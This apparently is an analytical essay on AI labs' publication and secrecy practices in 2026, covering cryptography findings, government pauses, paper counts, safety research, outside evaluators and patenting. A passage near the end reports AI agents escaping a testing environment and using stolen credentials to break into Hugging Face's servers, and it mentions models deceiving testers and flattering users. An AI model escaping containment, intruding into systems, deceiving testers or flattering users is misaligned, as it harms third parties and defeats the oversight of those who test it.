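In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard too. Anthropic published its own refutation and wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16 without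 human input.

A proof is unusually easy to separate from the model that produced it, because readers can check each step without knowing the model's size or how the lab trained it. The transformer paper, by contrast, described a way to build better models, which rivals could use immediately. By publishing a proof, a lab can impress customers, investors and possible recruits while telling competitors very little about how to build a similar model. Competitors do learn that a model can solve the problem, which may persuade them to try.

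The two labs also reached the same result within weeks of each other, so either lab would have gained little from secrecy and risked losing the credit by waiting.

Even pure mathematics can have consequences for security. By the end of November, OpenAI's refutation had already been used in new attacks on some structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption systems. The attacks ran only slightly faster than exponential time, but they show how quickly a published theorem can be applied in a more sensitive field.

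### How outsiders reviewed Anthropic's cryptography papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Governments and companies are adopting lattice encryption because it should resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the others strengthen the case for a slower type of lattice system. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government two weeks before publication.

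Several of those cryptographers belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group launched just before the papers came out, amid online rumours that AI had broken common encryption. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly from universities, who serve in a personal capacity. It advises on how to disclose a break in an encryption system and tell the people affected. It published its assessment the same day as Anthropic's papers, so readers who heard about the attack could also find out how dangerous it was.

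According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack matters in theory but poses no present danger. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block in the system. In the simplest such formula, *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the result by about 131,000. The same doubling multiplies 2 to the power *n* by a 78-digit number, so an attack of the first kind gains an enormous advantage over one of the second kind as *n* grows.

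But the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. At that size the attack is much slower than older ones, which are themselves far from practical. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions. It recommended that everyone keep moving to the new standards. It also expected the attack to improve soon, so publication carries some risk, because people who want to break the systems can work on it too.

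This was a much better check than a lab gets by issuing a technical report on its own, but reviewers can't easily confirm that a lab looked hard for attacks beyond the ones it shows them and found none. CIRG had to take Anthropic's word that it had found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice systems. Such a failure is reassuring only if the lab made a serious attempt, so CIRG urged labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

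### The weaknesses that the labs kept secret

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a second set of findings very differently. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

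Anthropic had given the exact day for the 3-SAT algorithm. Combined with public information about the companies' models, such dates could help an adversary judge how capable a model must be to find the same weaknesses. They would also show a competitor how quickly the lab's models were improving.

Replacing encryption takes time, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the details now could let attackers use them against others who haven't yet replaced their encryption. But two labs found weaknesses independently, so a third may as well, and the companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. Secrecy therefore helps only if defenders finish replacing their encryption before someone else makes the discovery.

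Withholding the details also had costs. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected systems or explained whether the findings broke them or only weakened the mathematics behind them. Without those details, people online claimed that banks might be exposed within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of seemingly mixed messages in which Bitcoin fell sharply, shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply and even experts struggled to judge the danger. The labs could probably have said earlier, without helping an attacker much, that there was no immediate threat.

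### What the American government asked for

The joint statement confirms that the government had a say in disclosure. The claim that it also asked the labs to stop the research comes from press reports. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that they were progressing unexpectedly fast. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three agreed.

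*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. Several other outlets carried the Reuters story without independently confirming it, including in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The reported pause at Anthropic doesn't necessarily conflict with its publication of the lattice papers, since it could have obtained those results earlier.

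According to Reuters, the NSA was also considering permanent rules. Staff doing sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The labs already describe a similar arrangement for giving the government a first look, but the new rule would make it compulsory. The clearance rule could change more, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally can't get clearances. It could also make it harder to collaborate with academic cryptographers, whom Anthropic relied on to review its papers.

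A lab that delays publishing a weakness can still warn the people who need to repair their systems, but if it pauses the research, it can't warn them about weaknesses it never looked for. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research on these grounds and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument for a pause is stronger if attackers are likely to steal the labs' work, because the research would then help them as well as defenders.

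The government has also intervened in model releases. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate but switched both models off worldwide, because it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models, mostly out of public view. So when a lab delays a release without explanation, the government may have made the decision.

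### Safety or commercial advantage

Labs often give safety as a reason for secrecy, but secrecy often helps them commercially too. One way to separate the two motives is to ask who could use the withheld information. If it would help an attacker but not a competitor, safety is the likelier motive. The table applies this test to the main cases. The judgements are rough and concern only which motive fits each decision, since outsiders can't know what the decision-makers were thinking.

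| What the lab held back | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 model, for nine months | Some | Some | Mostly safety |
| GPT-4's size, data and training method | Little directly | Great | Mostly commercial |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, for six months | Little in most cases | Great | Commercial |
| DeepMind's results unfavourable to Gemini | Little in most cases | Some, for marketing | Commercial |
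| Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities | Great | Little | Safety |
| Weaknesses in today's encryption | Great | Little | Safety |
| How the labs found those weaknesses | Great | Great | Both |
| How labs train models that make such discoveries | Great, with enough computing power | Great | Both |

OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4's size and training data looks mostly commercial, because those details would have been of little use to someone who wanted to misuse the model. Sutskever's comments support this reading. OpenAI could argue that the details would have helped less careful developers build equally powerful systems, but the same could be said of nearly anything useful to a competitor, so the argument doesn't show whether the motive was safety or commercial advantage. The two motives are just as hard to separate in Anthropic's policy on capabilities research.

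The end date of a restriction can suggest whether a lab is trying to prevent harm or protect its lead. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps as it watched for misuse, and the case for hiding a weakness in encryption fades as people replace the affected systems. A fixed six-month embargo isn't tied to a danger in this way, but it would make sense if the lab wanted to stay ahead of competitors for six months.

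Safety explanations are most convincing when a lab gives something up. OpenAI limited Astra's cybersecurity abilities and so turned away, at least for a while, customers who would have paid for them. But OpenAI also had something to gain, because both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to show that they were responsible.

Labs that call for limits on what others may release are harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. The danger is real, since a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Within days OpenAI and Google signed the letter against restricting open weights, but Anthropic declined. Quartz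 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban and called for compulsory safety tests on all capable models, open or closed. That rule would burden Anthropic too, which makes the safety motive more believable, although a large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

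## How much AI companies publish

A lab can keep its most valuable findings secret and still publish hundreds of papers. Several teams have tried to count what AI companies publish, and their totals differ widely because they count different companies and kinds of paper.

### The startups that publish nothing

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues posted a preprint about AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. According to the Chinese-language article *More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper* (Xu, 2026), they searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first author, who has usually done most of the work, or its corresponding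 author, who answers questions about it.

Researchers found 2,077 papers by AI unicorns (private startups valued at $1 billion or more), of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the unicorns' papers made up about one in a thousand of all AI papers.

The top 5% of companies, about 16 firms, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's standard. Many of those employees aren't researchers, but eight is still few for a company with so much influence on the field.

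Ioannidis finds it contradictory that companies claim to be transforming science while leaving no scientific record, and he asks how anyone else can tell whether their claims are true. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing startup later exposed as a fraud, had no peer-reviewed research behind it.

The comparison with Theranos fits some AI companies better than others. A patient can't check whether a blood test is accurate, but a business can try a coding assistant before paying for it. Papers matter more when a startup claims that its system discovers drugs or its model is safe, because customers can't easily test these claims. Many unicorns probably sell products built on another company's model and have little research to report, so it would be a mistake to assume that over half of them are hiding something.

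### What the study leaves out

The biggest gap is the listed companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft run some of the world's largest AI laboratories, but they aren't unicorns because they sell shares to the public. Stanford HAI noted in December 2025 that seven established AI companies, including Google and Meta, made up more than 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints by whether their authors worked at companies, universities or both. They found 2,594 papers from 2025 alone that were written entirely by company researchers, more than Ioannidis and colleagues found for the unicorns in 28 years. Maganur and Kejriwal included firms of every size, but they covered only one subject category on one preprint server.

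The unicorn study also leaves out papers led by academics, even if company researchers did much of the work. Maganur and Kejriwal found 7,441 papers from 2025 with both company and university authors, almost three times as many as companies published alone. Some of these joint papers had a lead author from the company and would have met Ioannidis's standard, but many probably didn't.

Finally, the study didn't track blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says in Xu's article that peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for a startup. Many startups therefore announce a model in a blog post or report and release code or data with it.

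### Whether papers are the right thing to count

Ghosh argues that it matters much more whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on its work than whether the result appears in a journal or on a blog. This seems right, since an outsider can do more with a downloadable model announced in a blog post than with a refereed paper that comes without code. But a blog post without code, data or weights is less useful than either, and a count of blog posts would include many of those.

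Releasing code doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. In July 2026 SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reported on its attempt to rerun the experiments in the 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. According to Synced's Chinese-language article *OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more* (2026), only 104 of the papers had open code. SAI completed 105 full reruns and reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims in only eight of them; the median was under a third. Some code wouldn't run, some papers lacked files or instructions, and some experiments relied on public models that had since gone offline.

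That is far worse than the 86% in Gundersen and colleagues' small test of older papers, though that test also counted partial successes. SAI's sample mixes company and university papers, so it can't show whether companies release better code than academics, but it does suggest that Ghosh's standard is demanding. The median cost of a full rerun was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each, so few outsiders will check a company's results even if it releases everything.

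Other researchers Xu quotes weren't surprised that the unicorns publish so little, since AI companies often gain less from disclosure than drug companies with strong patents. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned whether more publishing would be an improvement. She thinks AI research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

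### The rise of company authors after 2012

Only a few years ago, researchers worried that companies were publishing too much. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities were crowding out other institutions.

Ahmed and Wahed wanted to know how much of this came from deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, in which a computer learns from examples using a large network of simple units. Deep learning became popular suddenly after 2012, when a network trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest called ImageNet. Few researchers had expected its sudden rise, so Ahmed and Wahed could treat it as something like an experiment. They used conferences in other parts of computer science, which deep learning had barely touched, to estimate what would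 have happened at the AI conferences without it.

Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate predicted, a large increase for firms that averaged 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. The world's top 50 universities published 40 more than predicted, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. The firms increased their output partly by writing more papers on their own and partly by working with elite universities.

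The estimate relies on comparing AI with other kinds of computing, but companies might have moved into AI faster even if nobody had won a contest with graphics chips, perhaps because search and advertising already depended on it. The growth of AI conferences alone can't easily explain the losses at lower-ranked universities, since growth should have helped them too. Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to computing power. Their analysis of the papers' wording supports this, as the large firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

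The rise was unusual for its time. Across American industry, companies had been publishing fewer papers relative to their sales for decades.

### Counts up to 2025

The most recent figures come from Maganur and Kejriwal, who collected every paper listed under artificial intelligence on the preprint server arXiv from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to classify the authors' employers. The last column shows the two kinds of company paper combined, as a share of the total.

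| Year | Company authors only | Company and university authors | All papers | Share with a known company author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 729 | 2,528 | 12,520 | 26% |
| 2022 | 822 | 3,186 | 14,805 | 27% |
| 2023 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 21,847 | 27% |
| 2024 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 33,061 | 25% |
| 2025 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 44,832 | 22% |

The number of papers with a company author roughly tripled in four years, so the secrecy that spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 didn't stop companies in general from publishing. The number of papers with only company authors grew about as fast as the whole field, so their share stayed just under 6%.

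The fall in the company share from 26% to 22% may not be real, because the model couldn't classify 32% of the papers in 2021 and 37% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and found a company author on about 29% of the 2021 sample and 38% of the 2025 sample. Applying these rates to all the unclassified papers gives a company share of about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. With samples of 50, the true share could easily have risen or fallen by several points, but there is no sign of a collapse.

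Each paper counts equally in these totals, whether it comes from Google or a ten-person startup. If Google had halved its output while hundreds of new firms began to publish, the table could look the same.

Figures for individual companies are patchier, and the most useful come from studies of how companies work with universities. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 612 papers from Microsoft Research Asia, 544 from Alibaba, 407 from the rest of Microsoft, 203 from Tencent, 98 from Meta, 80 from Huawei, 57 from Google and 44 from Baidu. The changes in ranking it describes date from 2017 and 2019, so these totals are hardly current.

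*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), whose data run to 2024, counts only papers that companies wrote with outside partners, and it gives a very different picture of Google. It lists 950 by Google Research in computer vision and another 348 by Google in machine learning. Alibaba leads in general AI with 474, and the Chinese company SenseTime has 371 in computer vision. No Chinese company is in the top 15 in machine learning.

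One study counts 57 papers from Google, which makes it a minor publisher, while the other counts 950 and ranks it first in computer vision. Much of the gap probably comes from which conferences each study covers and whether it treats Google, Google Research and DeepMind as one organisation or three. It is safer to conclude that Alibaba and Tencent are among the main corporate publishers, alongside the American firms. Neither study can show whether any of these companies has published less since 2022.

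### Has publishing fallen?

The best evidence that companies are publishing less comes from conferences. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one company author at five leading AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped noticeably. They also say that companies are publishing fewer papers, but the chart they cite shows percentages, and the five conferences together grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. For the number of company papers to have fallen over those three years, the companies' share would have had to drop by more than 45%, for example from 30% to below 16.5%. That is possible but would be a very steep decline.

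Funding figures show a similar pattern for an earlier period. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. If those percentages applied to the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, the number of funded papers would have barely changed, from about 650 to about 630. Companies can also write papers without being listed as funders, so a drop in the funded share doesn't necessarily mean they were less involved.

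Companies probably publish at least as many papers as they did in 2021, and certainly more preprints, but their work makes up a smaller share of the papers at leading conferences.

Coakley and colleagues found that companies now document their conference papers better than academics do. But companies' reports on their best models leave out much more technical detail than they did before GPT-4. For a competitor or an academic who wants to know how the leading models work, this loss of detail matters more than any change in the number of papers.

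The companies may also be publishing a smaller share of their research. Suppose a lab had 100 researchers who wrote 50 papers in 2018, and 1,000 who wrote 200 in 2025. It now publishes four times as many papers, but only one for every five researchers instead of one for every two. If each researcher does as much work as before, the lab is keeping far more of it private.

Something like this has probably happened at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, given what their current and former staff have said about publication rules and how few people at OpenAI publish regularly. It may not be true of companies in general, many of which have much less to hide. Paper counts can't settle the question because they include only published work. A lab could settle it for its own research by reporting how many projects it finished in a year and how many of them it published.

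## Publishing research on safety

Some labs reveal little about how they build their models but publish a lot about how to make models safe. Anthropic's policy of withholding capabilities research and sharing safety research is the clearest example, and it makes commercial sense.

Unlike a cheaper way to train models, a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users mostly doesn't help a rival win customers, so a few months' lead in it is worth little. A lab may even gain when rivals adopt its safety method. Suppose a serious accident at a rival would cost the lab $1 billion in lost customers and new regulation, and publishing the method cuts the chance of such an accident by one percentage point. Publishing is then worth $10 million to the lab, before counting any benefit to its reputation or hiring.

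All AI labs benefit when the industry has fewer accidents, whether or not they contributed to the safety research. This gives a lab a reason to share the safety research it has done, but a weaker reason to pay for that research in the first place, because it can wait for another lab to do the work. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and companies tend to produce too little of it.

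Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research when a safety method improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI published a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers. The method reduced harmful output and made models much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits applied research on alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended, with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Publishing this work also meant that rivals could use it to catch up.

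A finding about the company's own model is riskier to publish. If a lab reports that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, competitors can quote the report to customers, and people suing the company can quote it in court. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best records of such harms and the least incentive to study them publicly. They suggest legal protection for companies that share those records in good faith, like the protection American banks have when they report suspicious transactions. Without such protection, a company might decide not to investigate a problem, leaving no findings to share.

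### What labs publish about safety

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities released from January 2020 to March 2025. Using a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

For most comparisons, credit for each paper was divided among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers were about safety.

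Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than every one of the universities. Anthropic and OpenAI published far fewer, but each received more citations for its safety work than any of the universities did. Across all generative AI topics, DeepMind published 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62.

These totals are rough. Strauss and colleagues added research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercount Meta's output. They also missed about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on human ratings, which would have raised the company's citation total for all its work by nearly three quarters.

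The companies' safety research focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to harms that appear once people use a model. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and the companies' share, calculated from those counts.

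| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
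| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Relative to their usual share of research, companies contributed the most on accuracy, where a solution makes the product easier to sell, and the least on misinformation, where research is more likely to bring bad publicity than new customers. But research on flattery and persuasion could also embarrass a company, and the companies' share there was close to their average. There were only six papers, so one or two more would change the result.

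Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of these subjects. That is a share of all their papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Strauss's own summary of the study, mistakenly takes the figure to mean that 96% of corporate safety work stops before a product's release.

The study also leaves out system cards, the long documents that some labs issue with a new model. Labs report many of their models' failures there, so the study probably understates how much bad news they publish.

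### How often the research reaches products

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, looked for signs that people had used this kind of research. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, they identified 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability, written at both universities and companies.

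Patents cited only 97, or 5.6%, of the responsible-AI papers that Septiandri and colleagues studied. They conclude that responsible AI has lower rates than computer vision, where 16.9% of papers reached "patents or code repositories", and language processing, where 18.7% did. But 860 of the responsible-AI papers, or 49%, had a public code repository, so the comparison can only hold for patents.

Even the 49% is too high as an estimate for the field. The team added many papers to its sample because they had public code, and it dropped papers with few citations. The patent figure is too low, because responsible-AI papers took more than eight years on average to reach a patent, and the newest papers in the sample had hardly any time to do so.

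The low patent rate is consistent with companies giving up little by publishing safety research, but it's weak evidence because much of the use of AI research doesn't show up in patents. Use is also uneven. In sustainability, nine of the 115 papers reached patents, and those nine received 52% of the topic's academic citations.

### Who decides what outside evaluators can publish

A company can also let outside evaluators examine its models and publish the results. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

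In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

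Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a milder account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters' sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

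Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The companies also choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

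On November 5 METR published an assessment based on more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that could alarm regulators, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

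### What employees can say

DeepMind staff have been contesting a different kind of restriction, a non-disparagement clause in their contracts that bars them from criticising Google even after they leave. Researchers petitioned managers to remove it, according to a November 2026 Washington Post report relayed in the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause.

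Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. One employee told the Post that an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. On November 6, Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff, and gave part of the credit to Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer.

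A company has a good reason to stop former employees from revealing how it trains its models. That reason doesn't apply to criticism that reveals no secrets, so the clause protects Google's reputation more than its technology.

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI had hired METR to investigate a serious incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details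 before sharing anything.

OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, but it didn't explain what the three had done. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about the firings has discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know what they were allowed to share may tell evaluators less than the rules permit.

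### Public good or good publicity

Labs often suggest that their safety papers provide a public good, but the papers can also be read as mainly a way to look responsible to customers, recruits and governments. These readings can both be true of the same paper, and a rival can use a sound method whatever the publisher's motive. The motive matters most for what stays unpublished, because a lab that publishes for its reputation will tend to withhold bad news about its own models.

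Publishing bad news is therefore a useful test of a company's openness only if the news wouldn't have come out anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The disclosure was embarrassing, but Hugging Face could have revealed the break-in. Bringing in METR, which published a detailed report in August, is better evidence of openness, since OpenAI could have investigated privately. OpenAI also admitted in 2025 that it had no specific tests for flattery when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but users had already noticed the flattery.

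Findings that only the lab knows about are a harder test of its willingness to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

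The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the less comfortable possibility. But the public knows about the omission because Anthropic showed METR the private version. DeepMind looks less open because it was reportedly reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad.

A lab may gain even from publishing bad news about its own model. Reporting that a model tried to deceive its testers can make the lab look honest and the model look powerful. The claim that a lab publishes for the public good is more convincing if the lab also delays a release or loses sales as a result, or if it promises to publish a test's results before it knows them.

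The best evidence of a lab's openness would be the share of its unfavourable findings that it publishes. Two labs that each publish two unfavourable findings look equally open, but if the first found only those two and the second found twelve, the second has hidden ten. An evaluator with access to a lab's internal records could count the unpublished unfavourable findings and report the number without revealing the findings themselves, as long as the lab couldn't redact the number.

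## Publishing and patenting the same invention

A company can publish a method and still keep rivals from using it without a licence if it also patents the method. Economists can compare the resulting patent-paper pairs with inventions that a firm patented but did not publish.

### Which comes first

The safest order is to apply for the patent and then publish. Suppose a lab applies on February 20 and posts a preprint on March 1. The preprint can't count against the application, because it came later. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, in August of the next year, so the preprint may be the only public account of the invention for more than 17 months. Publishing therefore has a drawback even with a patent pending, because rivals can start learning from the method much sooner.

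That head start used to be longer. American patent applications once stayed secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. According to *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), a 1999 law shortened the secrecy by about two years. Many of the patents that economists have matched with papers date from before the change.

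If the lab publishes first, American law still gives it a year to apply for a patent. Mondaq's *First to Invent, First to File or First to Disclose* explains that when Congress reformed patent law in 2011, it kept this grace period to accommodate research institutions that need to publish. The European Patent Office, however, generally treats an inventor's own earlier paper as prior art, so a lab that posts a preprint on March 1 and applies on March 2 may get an American patent but usually not a European one.

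Readers learn different things from a patent and a paper. A patent explains how to make the invention, and its claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. The applicant doesn't normally have to show that the invention beats existing methods. An AI paper usually compares the invention with those methods, and often comes with code. The comparison may be the most valuable part for a rival, because it shows which of many possible methods is worth copying.

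### How to match a patent with a paper

A patent and a paper on the same invention usually don't cite each other. A patent applicant who cited an earlier paper on the invention could be supplying evidence that it wasn't new. Economists therefore have to find these patent-paper pairs in other ways.

Researchers can start matching patents to papers by names and dates. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a public set of pairs in which at least one inventor is also an author and the paper came out within nine years of the patent. But a productive researcher might have ten patents and 40 papers in that time, which makes 400 possible pairs, nearly all of them false matches.

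The next step is to compare the texts. A language model turns the title and abstract of each document into a list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*).

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the patent's list is (3, 4), one paper's is (4, 3) and another's is (5, 0). All three have a vector length of 5. The first paper scores (3×4 + 4×3)/25, or 0.96, and the second scores (3×5 + 4×0)/25, or 0.6, so the first is the better match.

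Patents are hard to compare with papers because lawyers and scientists describe the same thing in different words. To deal with this, Rose and colleagues built Pat-SPECTER by taking a model trained on scientific papers and training it further on about 300,000 European patents. For each patent, the model was trained to give higher scores to other patents that examiners had cited than to ones they had not.

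In an easy test, Pat-SPECTER ranked 30 papers, five of which were cited by a given patent. The highest-ranked cited paper came at an average position of 1.06, where 1 is perfect. GTE-large, a general model not trained specifically on patents, scored 1.07, so the extra training may not matter much.

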